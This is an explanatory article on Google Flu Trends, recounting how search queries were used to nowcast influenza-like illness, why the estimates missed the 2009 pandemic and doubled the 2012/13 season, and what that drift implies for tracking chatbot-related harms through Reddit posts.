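# Google Flu Trends and the tracking of AI harms through Reddit posts

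## How counting words can stand in for counting cases

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a public website that ran from 2008 to 2015, on which Google estimated flu levels from people's searches. It is probably the best-known attempt to follow a health problem by counting words instead of patients, and its errors are also well known. Researchers now apply the same idea to harms from artificial intelligence, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, by counting and scoring posts on the discussion site Reddit to get early warning. Whether the flu errors will recur there depends on how the number of words relates to the number of people affected, and on where that relation can fail.

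### Why official figures come late

Public health surveillance is the steady gathering and analysis of data on a disease, injury or other health event so that officials can act on it. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, which German, Lee and colleagues wrote for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives roughly this definition. For flu, CDC relies on ILINet, a network of health care providers. Each week about 4,000 of them report how many patients they saw and how many of those had influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. The reports covered more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. Google set out to estimate the national percentage of visits that were for ILI, which CDC calculates from these reports.

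The percentage arrives late because several steps have to happen first. Someone falls ill, decides to see a doctor and gets an appointment. The clinic then records and reports the visit, and the agency processes the report. Under the Wyoming Department of Health's *ILINet Reporting Instructions* (2023), clinics had until noon on Tuesday, October 11, 2022 to report the week of October 2 to 8. CDC usually publishes on Fridays, according to Delphi Epidata's *FluView (ILINet)*. On that schedule, a patient who saw a doctor on Sunday, October 2 would have entered the public figures around October 14, twelve days later, and those figures were still preliminary.

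Flu cases are reported relatively quickly. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) found that ILINet captures over 80% of its cases in the week patients seek care. For dengue in Puerto Rico, which requires a laboratory test, the figure was about 4%. Delays run to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*, a paper on correcting for them. Such delays can defeat the purpose of a reporting system. German and colleagues cite a study of Shigella, a gut infection, in which the typical case reached health officials 11 days after the first symptoms, long enough for the patient to infect others and for those people to infect more.

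A nowcast is an estimate of the present level of something whose official figure arrives later. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* notes that economists routinely nowcast gross domestic product and inflation. One way to nowcast an illness is to adjust the official counts. The newest counts are always too low because some reports haven't arrived yet, so statisticians work out from past weeks what fraction usually comes in late and scale the count up. McGough and colleagues trace the technique to insurers, who have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but haven't been reported. Another way is to use different data that arrives immediately and rises and falls with the illness, as Google did with search queries.

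### Proxies, and what can go wrong with them

A data stream used this way is a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for something hard to count. Proxies are common in medicine. ILINet's percentage is itself a proxy for flu, because any germ that causes fever and a cough or sore throat adds to it, as CDC points out.

Eysenbach (2009), in *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, sorted online proxies into measures of what people look for, such as searches, and measures of what people publish, such as posts. Measures of what people publish can differ greatly from case counts because they depend on public attention as well as on illness. When Eysenbach plotted the number of Canadian web pages about each cancer against the number of people who get it, breast cancer was an extreme outlier. It had far more coverage than cancers of similar burden, including prostate cancer, which is about as common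 and as deadly.

A constant surplus of pages matters little to someone tracking one cancer over time, but a surplus that grows or shrinks looks just like a change in the disease. This is an example of drift, a change over time in the relation between a proxy and the thing it stands for. Detecting drift requires a reference measure, an independent measurement of the thing itself. For GFT, this was ILINet.

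### Reddit, and how software reads it

Reddit is a site where people post text, links and pictures, usually under a pseudonym, and others comment and vote on them. It is divided into forums called subreddits, each devoted to one subject and named with the prefix r/, as in r/ChatGPT. Volunteer moderators set each forum's rules and remove posts that break them. The site had 130.3 million daily visitors in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026), though the company warned that the number could soon fall by a tenth or more because search engines were sending it fewer people. Most visitors only read. Those who write often do so at length about their own lives, and their posts are attractive to researchers because they are dated and already sorted by subject.

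Nobody can read every post, so software does the first pass. Sentiment analysis automatically scores text as positive, negative or neutral. The simplest programs add up the scores of individual words, using a preset list, while others learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. Both kinds measure the tone of a post, which can be a poor guide to harm. Someone who writes that a chatbot is the best friend they have ever had will probably score as positive, but may be describing the dependence that a researcher is looking for.

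A topic model groups posts by finding words that tend to appear together, so researchers don't have to choose the subjects in advance. "Refund", "billing" and "subscription" might form one group and "lonely", "companion" and "girlfriend" another. The researcher then reads a sample from each group, names it and tracks its share of all posts from week to week. This method can reveal a complaint that nobody thought to search for. But the groups are based only on patterns of words, so the "lonely" group would include posts from people a chatbot has helped as well as people it has hurt.

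To count posts about a particular harm, researchers use a detector, which may be a list of keywords, a classifier trained on labelled examples or a large language model with written instructions. Two measures of how well it works are precision, the share of flagged posts that are correctly flagged, and recall, the share of relevant posts that are flagged. Epidemiologists call the corresponding measures predictive value positive and sensitivity. Recall on Reddit covers only people who posted, but German and colleagues define sensitivity over all cases in the population, so a person who falls ill without anyone noticing counts as a miss.

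### One equation

The places where error can enter fit into one equation. It comes from no published tracker and is only a piece of bookkeeping, put together here so that each kind of error has its own letter:

**flagged share = (H × d × s + W × f) / N**

- H is the number of people harmed in some period, say a month.
- d is their posting rate, the chance that a person who has been harmed writes a post about it. For simplicity, nobody writes more than one.
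- s is the chance that the detector recognises such a post, which is its recall.
- W is the number of other posts, and f is the rate at which the detector wrongly flags them.
- N is the number of all posts.

The division by N is there because the internet grows. Eysenbach recommended relative figures over raw counts for that reason.

Suppose that chatbots harm 50,000 people in January and another 50,000 in February, and that a newspaper runs a long story about the harm at the end of January. Some people who would have kept quiet recognise themselves in the story and post about their experience, which raises the posting rate from 1% to 2%. Nothing about the harm or the detector changes.

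| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed (H) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Posting rate (d) | 1% | 2% |
| Posts about the harm (H × d) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged (s = 80%) | 400 | 800 |
| Other posts (W) | 99,500 | 99,000 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged (f = 0.05%) | about 50 | about 50 |
| Flagged share of all posts (N = 100,000) | 0.45% | 0.85% |

The tracker shows a rise of 89% in a harm that has not risen. Checking the detector would not expose the mistake, because its recall is 80% in both months and its precision improves from 89% to 94% as true posts increase and false alarms stay the same. But the tracker's sensitivity in the epidemiologists' sense, the share of harmed people it picks up, doubled from 0.8% in January (400 of 50,000) to 1.6% in February. German and colleagues say that a system with low sensitivity can still follow trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably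 constant, and they list heightened awareness of a problem among the things that can change it.

The other variables can change too. If an unrelated craze doubled the number of posts while harm and the posting rate stayed at their January values, the flagged share would drop from 0.45% to 0.25%.

Part of the equation is well known. Statisticians use the term quantification for estimating how common a category is in a set of texts, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the standard formula: the flagged share equals the true share times s, the rate at which true cases are flagged, plus the remaining share times f, the rate at which other texts are flagged. To get the true share, one subtracts f from the flagged share and divides by s − f. Practitioners have done this since at least the 1960s, according to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016).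 Applied to the table, the correction gives exactly the true counts, 500 posts for January and 1,000 for February.

The number of posts depends on both the number of people harmed (H) and the share of them who post (d). Because the equation includes only the product of H and d, 50,000 harmed people who post at a rate of 1% produce the same count as 5,000 who post at 10%. A better detector can't distinguish these cases. Researchers have to learn the posting rate from outside Reddit, for example by asking a sample of harmed people whether they ever posted about it.

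### Three uses of a count

How much this matters depends on what the count is for. German and colleagues distinguish between using a surveillance system to detect health events in time to act, to detect trends and to estimate magnitude. A count of posts can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another.

Noticing a new kind of harm is the least demanding task. The posting rate can be unknown and unstable, as long as some people post and the detector catches some of their posts. With the January rates, a harm that had reached only 300 people would still produce at least one flagged post about nine times in ten. A person would then have to find it among about 50 false alarms, which would take an afternoon. At a larger scale, investigating false alarms becomes expensive, and CDC listed this cost as a reason for caution in a supplement to the guidelines on early outbreak detection.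 The weak point is s, because a detector built around known harms may miss a new one altogether, so this task tends to fall to topic models and human readers.

A tracker can detect a change in the frequency of a known harm without knowing d, s and f, as long as they stay constant. If the posting rate had stayed at 1% and the number of harmed people had doubled, the flagged share would have made the same jump from 0.45% to 0.85%, and this time the jump would have reflected a real rise in harm. A high rate of false flags makes such a rise look smaller. With f at 0.5% instead of 0.05%, a true doubling of harm would raise the flagged share by only 44%.

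Surveillance systems have rules for deciding when a change is real. CDC treats a weekly change in the ILI percentage as a rise or fall only if it exceeds 0.1 percentage points, the average weekly change when little flu is circulating. It also compares the percentage with a baseline, 3.1% for the 2025–26 season, which is the mean for weeks with little flu in the past three seasons plus two standard deviations. These rules help separate real changes from chance variation, but they don't detect drift. Chance alone would move a count of 450 flagged posts by about 21 in a typical month. The jump of 400 in the example is about 19 times that, so a statistical test would find it highly significant even if drift caused it.

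Estimating the level of harm is the most demanding use because it requires the actual values of d, s and f at the time. Assuming that the posting rate was still 1% in February would give an estimate of 100,000 harmed people from that month's posts, twice the true number.

Even the share of posts is easy to estimate wrongly. Researchers who sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral mostly want the share in each category, and simply counting the labels usually estimates those shares poorly, according to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021). *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows why with a formula in which, for fixed error rates, the raw count is unbiased at only one value of the true share. For the detector in the table, that value is about 0.25% of posts. The raw count is too low when the true share is above that value and too high when it is below. In the experiments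 of *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020), all the methods did well when the true share was close to the share in the training data, but methods that correct for misclassification did much better than the others when it was further away.

GFT attempted this hardest use. It estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for ILI, and the estimate could be checked against ILINet's figure within about two weeks.

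## 2006 to 2009: flu estimates from search queries

Before Google tried this, Eysenbach showed in a 2006 paper that Canadians' flu-related searches on Google rose and fell with the number of flu cases. Google didn't share search data with outside researchers, so Eysenbach bought an advertisement. According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Canadians who searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms" during the 2004–05 flu season saw an ad that asked whether they had the flu and linked to a patient education website. As the advertiser, Eysenbach could see how often the ad appeared and how often people clicked on it. Changes in searches came about a week before changes in visits to the doctors who report flu cases in Canada. Eysenbach took this to mean that people often look things up before they see a doctor. A similar experiment with SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in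 2003, had not been sensitive enough to detect it.

*Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance*, published by Polgreen, Chen and colleagues in October 2008, used Yahoo's own search logs. The team, which included a Yahoo researcher, chose the search terms by hand. They counted searches containing "flu" or "influenza", but excluded any that also contained "bird", "avian" or "pandemic", which pointed to bird flu. One version also excluded searches containing "vaccine", "vaccination" or "shot", because most people get vaccinated before the flu season starts.

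Polgreen and colleagues compared the share of such searches with the percentage of laboratory samples that tested positive for flu and with deaths from pneumonia and flu. Searches predicted a rise in positive samples one to three weeks ahead and a rise in deaths up to five weeks ahead. The fit was modest within the nine US regions, where searches accounted for an average of 38% of the variation in positive samples two weeks later, ranging from 17% in the Mid-Atlantic to 57% in the East South Central region. The team warned that a news report or a celebrity's illness could set off searches unrelated to the spread of disease, but expected such spikes to be short and easy to recognise.

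### Picking 45 queries out of 50 million

Google opened Flu Trends to the public in November 2008. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), five people at Google and one at the CDC, explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They used software to search for any query whose popularity had followed the flu, rather than choosing words by hand or building in medical knowledge.

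They began with 50 million of the most common search queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008, and counted how often people in each state typed each one each week. They divided each count by the total number of searches in that state that week, and called the result the query fraction.

A query in this database was a complete, exact string of words, so "indications of flu", "flu indications" and "indications of the flu" were counted separately. The team did not merge synonyms, misspellings or translations, though they hoped to try that later.

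The researchers wanted to match the CDC's weekly ILI percentages for nine regions of the country, using 128 weeks of data between September 2003 and March 2007. For each query in each region, they fitted a small model that estimated the ILI percentage from that query alone. This came to 450 million models and took hundreds of machines.

A close fit to past data proves little when there are so many candidates, so they used cross-validation. They fitted each model to 96 of the 128 weeks and compared its estimates with CDC's figures for the other 32, and did this four times so that every week served once as a test. The score was a correlation, which is 1 when two series move in perfect step and 0 when neither tells you anything about the other's ups and downs. Each query ended up with 36 correlations, four for each of the nine regions, and the team ranked the queries by the average. (Before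 averaging they applied the Fisher Z-transformation, a standard rescaling that spreads out values close to 1.)

Looking for a good fit in all nine regions guarded against coincidence. Among 50 million queries, many will match one region's flu curve by luck, but far fewer will also match the differences between regions. This was less effective at excluding things that Americans everywhere look up in winter, and queries about high school basketball reached the top 100. Critics later charged that the method overfitted, meaning that it picked up chance patterns in the data along with the flu.

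To decide how many queries to keep, the team added up the query fractions of different numbers of top-scoring queries and checked how well each sum matched ILI percentages they had not used to fit the models. The match was best with 45 queries and got much worse after they added the 81st, "oscar nominations".

All 45 queries had some connection with flu. Of the next 55, 19 had none, and those 19 made up more than half of that group's search volume. Ginsberg and colleagues had deliberately left irrelevant queries in the pool because they feared throwing out useful ones. They also reasoned that unrelated queries at the top of the list would show that the method didn't work.

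Google published the topics of the 45 queries but kept the queries secret. Lyn Finelli, who headed surveillance in CDC's Influenza Division, explained in CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008) that people might search differently if they had seen the list.

Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), also from Google and CDC, later gave examples of the queries in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. They reported that only 14% of the queries in the original model contained the word "flu", and that these accounted for 2% of its search volume. Queries about complications of flu, such as "pnumonia", a common misspelling, made up 42% of the volume. Most of the rest concerned related diseases such as strep throat, antibiotics such as amoxicillin, and cold remedies. So the model mostly measured interest in illnesses that follow or resemble flu,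 and in the drugs people take for them. This works as long as those illnesses stay in their usual proportion to flu.

### From a share of searches to a share of visits

The final model had one input and one output. The input, Q, was the share of all searches in a region that matched any of the 45 queries. The output, I, was the share of doctor visits that were for ILI. The formula connecting them was:

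**logit(I) = c + α × logit(Q) + ε**

The logit of a share x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). A share must stay between 0 and 100%, but its logit can take any value, which suits a straight-line formula. The coefficient α sets how strongly the estimate responds to searches, c sets its general level, and ε is the error, the variation that searches don't account for. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the formula once, to all nine regions together, and used it for every region and state.

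Substituting Q into the right-hand side, leaving out the error term, and inverting the logit gives an estimate. *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data* (Doornik, 2010) gives the last step as I = 1/(1 + e^−logit(I)). The table shows the calculation for three values of Q, using c = 3 and α = 0.9, which are invented for the example.

| | Quiet week | Searches double | Searches double again |
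|---|---|---|---|
| Share of searches (Q) | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| logit(Q) | −7.60 | −6.91 | −6.21 |
| 3 + 0.9 × logit(Q) | −3.84 | −3.22 | −2.59 |
| Estimated share of visits (I) | 2.1% | 3.9% | 7.0% |

In the middle column, one search in a thousand matches the list, and the model estimates that ILI accounts for 3.9% of doctor visits. When the share of matching searches doubles, the estimate slightly less than doubles because α is below 1.

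Adding the 45 queries together kept the model simple but gave the most popular queries the most weight. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) points out that a sudden change in the use of a single query could distort the whole estimate.

### How well it matched CDC's figures

On the 1,152 data points used for fitting (128 weeks in nine regions), the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with CDC's percentages, with regions ranging from 0.80 to 0.96. The more important test used 42 later weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, which the team had kept out of all the earlier steps. The mean correlation in that test was 0.97, and no region was below 0.92. CDC didn't publish figures for individual states, but Utah provided its own, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with them.

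These numbers are impressive, but all nine regions went through the same flu seasons at about the same time, so the test amounted to little more than a check against one ordinary winter.

A high correlation can also hide large errors, since estimates that were always exactly half the true figure would have a correlation of 1. Doornik, an economist at Oxford, therefore looked at the size of the errors. From July 2007 to May 2008, GFT's national estimates were off by 18% of the true value on average, even though their correlation with CDC's figures over nearly the same weeks was 0.98. A model that used no search data, only the calendar and ILI figures at least two weeks old, was off by 10%.

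GFT's advantage was speed. Its estimates were about a day behind, while CDC's figures came out one to two weeks after the week they described. The team sent CDC preliminary estimates every week of the 2007–08 season. In the Mid-Atlantic region, the model showed a sharp rise in flu in week 5 of 2008, and on March 3 it indicated that flu had peaked in week 8. CDC's data later confirmed both the rise and the peak.

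This lead differs from the one in the Canadian study. Google's model was ahead of CDC's reports because Google could count searches faster than clinics could report patients. It was not designed to predict illness in advance. Ginsberg and colleagues considered time lags but decided not to use them, and matched each week's searches with the same week's doctor visits. Eysenbach, however, wrote that Google's results confirmed that people search a week before they see a doctor.

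### What had to stay the same

The counterpart of the posting rate for searches is the chance that someone with flu searches for it. Google didn't have to measure this chance or find out what people with flu type, because it calibrated GFT on several years of ILINet data. The calibration fitted c and α to the overall relation between searches and doctor visits, so they accounted for everything in between. They also accounted for searches by healthy people, provided that those searches rose and fell with flu in the usual way.

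For the estimates to stay accurate, people with flu had to search about as often as they had from 2003 to 2007 and use the same words. If half of those who typed "flu indications" had switched to a phrase outside the list, the count for that query would have halved with no change in illness. Cook and colleagues stated this condition when they wrote that they had expected GFT to detect a new flu virus with the usual symptoms as long as people kept searching for similar terms.

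Searches unrelated to flu also affected the estimate, so a big news event that led millions of people to search Google would have lowered it slightly.

Cook and colleagues note that ILINet's percentage depends on both how much flu there is and how many people with symptoms seek care. If people started going to the doctor for milder symptoms, CDC's figure could rise while searches stayed the same, and GFT would look wrong.

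CDC provided no regional data outside the flu season, so the team left those weeks out when fitting the model. The model still produced summer estimates, but the team had nothing to check them against. All the outbreaks in the data were of seasonal flu.

Finally, the formula did not include recent ILINet figures. Google could see how far off each estimate had been two weeks later, but the model did not use this information. An error could therefore continue until Google refitted the model, which it planned to do once a year.

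### The authors' warnings

Ginsberg and colleagues thought GFT's estimates were most useful as a reason to investigate further and collect direct measurements. They wrote that GFT could not replace laboratory tests or the existing reporting networks, which also record who is getting sick, something anonymous searches can't show.

Finelli told CIDRAP News that her division at CDC would check the estimates daily or several times a week, discuss anything unusual with Google, and then alert state and local health departments. This use didn't require exact estimates, and a false alarm would lead only to some phone calls.

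The authors expected false alarms. For example, they wrote that a recall of a popular cold or flu remedy would make people search for the product whether or not they were ill. The draft Google posted at the launch added that news coverage of GFT might change how people searched, by an amount that was hard to predict.

The researchers were least sure how the model would perform in a pandemic. It would work if people who caught a new strain typed the same queries as earlier flu patients, but "panic and concern among healthy individuals" might drive up searches and exaggerate the estimate. With the invented coefficients in the table, if worried healthy people doubled the share of flu searches from 0.10% to 0.20%, the estimate would rise from 3.9% to 7.0% of visits with no additional cases. In the pandemic that began in the spring of 2009, the original model's estimates were too low. Several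 years later, Google Flu Trends produced estimates about twice as high as they should have been.

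## 2009 to 2015: a missed pandemic wave, then estimates twice too high

A new flu virus, A/H1N1 or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States in the spring of 2009. Health officials detected it in an outbreak in Queens, New York, in late April, and doctor visits for ILI jumped across much of the country within days. GFT had been public for less than six months. From May to August, its national estimates stayed below the level expected without an epidemic.

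Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared ten seasons of GFT estimates with ILINet and with emergency department records from New York City. For each season they calculated a baseline, the percentage of visits expected at that time of year without a flu epidemic. They measured the size of an epidemic by its excess, the sum of the weekly percentage points above the baseline. The table gives their national figures for three epidemics. Google replaced the original model in September 2009, so the last two columns are for its successor.

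| | Spring 2009 | Autumn 2009 | 2012/13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | original | updated | updated |
| Peak share of visits, ILINet | 2.7% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Peak share of visits, GFT | 1.5% | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| Excess, ILINet | 10.3 | 59.2 | 27.3 |
| Excess, GFT | 0.3 | 43.8 | 73.2 |
| GFT excess divided by ILINet excess | 0.03 | 0.74 | 2.68 |

### The spring wave of 2009

The original model picked up about 3% of the excess illness in the spring wave. It did no better in New York City, where the pandemic hit harder than any other epidemic of the decade. ILI reached 14.3% of emergency visits there, and GFT put the peak at 1.4%. (The original model had no estimates for the city, so Olson and colleagues used those for New York State.)

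Google's engineers judged the model less harshly. In *Google Disease Trends*, a 2013 update, Copeland, Romano and colleagues described it as "slightly underestimating" the pandemic. Cook and colleagues conceded that it did badly in the first wave but concluded that it performed well over the pandemic as a whole, citing a correlation of 0.91 with ILINet from March to December 2009. But its estimates over those months were too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points, more than five times its average error in the previous six seasons.

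For the first wave alone, the two teams published results that seem impossible to reconcile. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29, equivalent to an R² of only 0.08, while Olson and colleagues reported an R² of 0.91. R² is the square of the correlation and gives the share of the variation in one series that a linear relationship with the other accounts for.

The difference probably comes from which weeks each team counted. Cook and colleagues left out the weeks of April 27 and May 3, when reported illness jumped, because of the "tremendous media attention" at the time. Olson and colleagues kept them in. With only about 15 weeks of data, one or two extreme points can create or erase a correlation.

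The higher R², 0.78 in New York City, shows that GFT's estimates moved at the right times, but they barely moved. The slope of the line was 0.05, which means that when ILI's share of emergency visits rose by one percentage point, GFT's estimate rose by a twentieth of a point.

### What people typed in 2009

The equation for flagged posts also applies to searches, with small changes. H is now the number of people with ILI, d is the average number of searches each of them makes about it, and s is the share of those searches that match Google's list. W is all other searches, f is the share of them that match the list anyway, and N is the total. Any change in d, s or f after the fitting would cause an error in the estimate.

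Cook and colleagues had access to the secret queries, so their account of 2009 is the best informed. In nearly every category, they found fewer matching searches than the amount of illness should have produced. To find which queries were responsible, they built small models that each used a single query. "Symptoms of flu" tracked ILINet throughout the pandemic, but "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia", which had tracked it just as closely in earlier years, fell well below it. The original model relied heavily on searches about such complications.

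Searches for names of the disease, such as "influenza a", did increase in the first months, but they made up only about 1% of the model's search volume. "Swine flu" was also a popular search, but neither the original model nor its replacement included it. Google chose the queries using data from earlier seasons, when hardly anyone had typed "swine flu". A list made this way can't include a name that people have only just begun to use, so s was zero for a patient who typed only the new name.

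The replacement went live on September 24, 2009. Google kept the basic method, added ILINet data from the first months of the pandemic and let less common queries compete for a place. The new list had about 160 queries instead of about 40, and the two had only 11 in common. This is how the search volume of each model was divided, according to Cook and colleagues:

| Type of query | Example | Original model | Updated model |
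|---|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu | "pnumonia" | 42% | 6% |
| Symptoms of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| Specific flu symptom | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Name for flu | "influenza a" | under 1% | 3% |

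Queries containing the word "flu" made up 72% of the new model's list, up from 14% of the old model's, but the new model drew on only a quarter as many searches.

The updated model's correlation with ILINet in the spring wave was 0.95, but Google had used those weeks to build it. It still detected only 28% of New York City's excess illness that spring. The autumn wave was a fairer test, and the national correlation was 0.99. But Olson and colleagues found that the model missed about a quarter of the excess illness nationally and showed New York City's wave rising and peaking three weeks too early.

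People also kept changing what they searched for. Queries for specific symptoms made up 39% of the updated model's volume before the pandemic, 28% in the first wave and 20% in the second. General queries about flu symptoms rose from 28% to 38% between the two waves. The total stayed roughly accurate because some categories grew as others shrank, which the method did not guarantee.

Cook and colleagues were unsure why the wording changed. They suggested that people who are ill in warm weather may describe it differently, or that this virus may have made them think less about bronchitis and pneumonia. They also noted that ILINet's own figures may have been too high in the spring, because worried people went to the doctor with mild symptoms. The equation has no letter for this kind of error in the reference measure. Such an error can't explain much of the gap, since the original model was just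 as far below ILINet's figures in the autumn, when fewer people were going to the doctor out of worry.

### Twice the true level in 2012/13

The updated model did fairly well for two mild winters. Copeland and colleagues calculated that, from the 2008 launch until autumn 2012, the national estimate was never off by more than 1.13 percentage points. The 2012/13 season then started early and was moderately severe. GFT's estimates made it look by far the worst in more than a decade, but doctors' reports indicated it was roughly as severe as 2003/04.

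Copeland and colleagues published the weekly figures around the peak, along with what the same model would have estimated if Google had retrained it on data from 2003 to 2012.

| Week starting | CDC | GFT | GFT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| December 30 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% |
| January 13 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% |
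| January 20 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% |

Illness was falling by the end of December, but GFT's estimates kept rising until mid-January. An official relying only on GFT would have thought the epidemic was still growing.

Copeland and colleagues wrote that when a flu season starts and peaks usually mattered more to them than the number of cases. GFT also got the timing wrong. Olson and colleagues counted a season as started when estimates rose above a statistical threshold and stayed there. By that definition, GFT's estimates put the start of the national epidemic eight weeks early, in late September, and its peak three weeks late.

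The weekly R² for the season was 0.90. Both series were low in autumn, high in midwinter and lower again by spring, and that shared pattern is enough to produce a high R². R² doesn't measure whether the level is right, and here the level was wrong by a factor of about two (the slope was 1.91). A high R² for the season is also weak evidence of accuracy in the weeks that mattered most. Over the five weeks in the table, the correlation is negative, about −0.76, although five points are very few.

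R² does reveal the problem when it is calculated over several seasons together. The original model's national R² was 0.91 for the weeks Google used to build it and 0.64 for the weeks from then until August 2009. The updated model's R² fell from 0.94 for the weeks used to build it to 0.73 across its four seasons of live use, although it was between 0.88 and 0.98 in each of those seasons taken separately. The combined fit was worse because the relationship between searches and illness drifted, so the same volume of searches corresponded to much less illness in 2013 than in 2010. Checking one season at a time will not detect this drift.

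*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) reports GFT's mean squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily, for six seasons. It was between 0.27 and 0.55 in five of them and 5.85 in 2012/13. Taking square roots, a typical miss was about 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points in the five seasons and about 2.4 points in 2012/13. Kandula and Shaman think GFT's bad reputation is largely the result of that one anomalous winter.

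### Healthy people reading the news

Google attributed the error to searches by people who were not ill but had been worried by news coverage. In the equation this is a rise in f, and it would have to be large. With the invented, illustrative coefficient of 0.9 used earlier, an estimate of 10.56% when the true figure is 4.52% requires about 2.8 times as many matching searches as that level of illness would normally bring.

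Google had prepared for short bursts like this. Copeland and colleagues describe "spike detectors", programs that removed a query from the model when its traffic suddenly rose beyond its past variation. Most bursts set off by the news lasted three to seven days, so the engineers designed the detectors for those and did not plan for searches that stayed high for an entire season.

Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch noted at the time, in *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2013), that flu was leading the national evening broadcasts and that Boston had declared a public health emergency. GFT was also in the news. Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, quotes headlines such as "The Google Flu Chart That's Blowing Everyone's Mind", and argues that high estimates led to alarming articles, which led to more searches and still higher estimates. If so, f depended partly on GFT's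 own output.

Other evidence shows that news can raise flu searches without a rise in flu. A local study, *Performance of eHealth Data Sources in Local Influenza Surveillance*, found that media reports and GFT estimates rose sharply together in weeks 18 to 22 of 2009, with no matching rise in flu cases or in calls to a nurse advice line. Google's researchers had feared such a false alarm in a pandemic, and it happened in some places in the same spring that the national US estimates were far too low. Years later, according to *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, ordinary flu searches peaked along with news about COVID-19, while CDC's ILI reports showed no such peak.

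*Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) tried to separate the two kinds of searcher statistically. It used the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to distinguish people who take up a product on their own from people who copy others. When the model was applied to searches, social influence played a larger role when GFT had greatly overestimated flu than when it had been right. This fits Google's account, but there were only four clear overestimates.

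None of this measures how much of the 2012/13 error came from the news. Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch were looking for this effect in their forecast, and their experience is a reason for caution. They first posted an analysis that showed GFT's bias changing sharply during the season, then found a mistake in it. In the corrected version, most regions were "a bit high" and the changes within the season were much less troubling. They called this result preliminary, and the worst weeks were still to come.

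### The errors began before the news did

The best-known critique is *The Parable of Google Flu*, which the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues published in *Science* in March 2014. Their reply to Google's explanation the same year, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), pointed out that GFT's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 21, 2011 to September 1, 2013. In the first week of 2012, a year before its errors drew wide coverage, GFT was about 65% too high. Few people noticed because there was little flu about, so the error in percentage points was only about a fifth of what it was a year later.

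They also objected to Google's evidence. Copeland and colleagues had printed a chart of news volume against GFT's errors, labelled as covering 2004 to 2013, but the news line seems to begin only in 2010. That leaves out two big scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. The updated model's estimates for both periods were fairly good, which would be surprising if news coverage badly distorted them.

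This last argument is weaker than the count of weeks. Google built the updated model in September 2009 from data that included both scares, so a query that had risen with the news and not with illness would have fit the data poorly and was unlikely to be selected. The estimates for those periods were good partly because the model had been fitted to them. Only the autumn of 2009 was a real test, and by then much of the public had been hearing about swine flu for months.

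A burst of news in one winter can't explain the 100 weeks of overestimates, because nearly all the errors point the same way for two years. *The Parable of Google Flu* also showed that one week's error predicted the next week's, so the overestimates persisted and Google could have detected them. The count of weeks does ignore the size of the errors, so a tiny miss in July counts the same as a six-point miss in January, and Kandula and Shaman's figures put 2011/12 among the normal seasons.

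### Google changed its own search engine

Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes Google's engineers made to the search engine had contributed to the overestimates. Google's search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Two earlier changes looked especially relevant. In June 2011 Google announced a change in how it suggested related searches, and in February 2012 it said it was now listing possible diagnoses for people who typed symptoms such as "fever" or "cough".

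Someone who searched for "flu" might now see a suggestion about flu treatments and click on it, turning one flu search into two. This raised d if the person was ill and f if they were not. Either way, the matching share rose with no change in illness, and it would have stayed up, as the errors did. The timing also fits, because the long run of high estimates began two months after the first announcement.

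For more direct evidence, *The Parable of Google Flu* used Google Correlate, a public tool that listed the searches whose popularity best matched a given curve. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with GFT's errors. The two changes would be expected to encourage those searches, but healthy people might also make them after watching the news, so the finding doesn't rule out Google's explanation. The obvious test is to compare users who saw the new suggestions with users who didn't, but nobody outside Google could run it.

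In a magazine column that April, Lazer (2014) wrote that Google had assumed a constant relation between searches and flu while the search technology and people's use of it were changing. Google had planned to refit the model every year, but Copeland and colleagues admit that it stopped after 2009 because the model seemed to be doing well. Based on their table, refitting would have removed about 47% of the total overestimate across those five weeks. A later analysis, *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024), also found that declining accuracy over time played a major role in GFT's errors in 2011–12.

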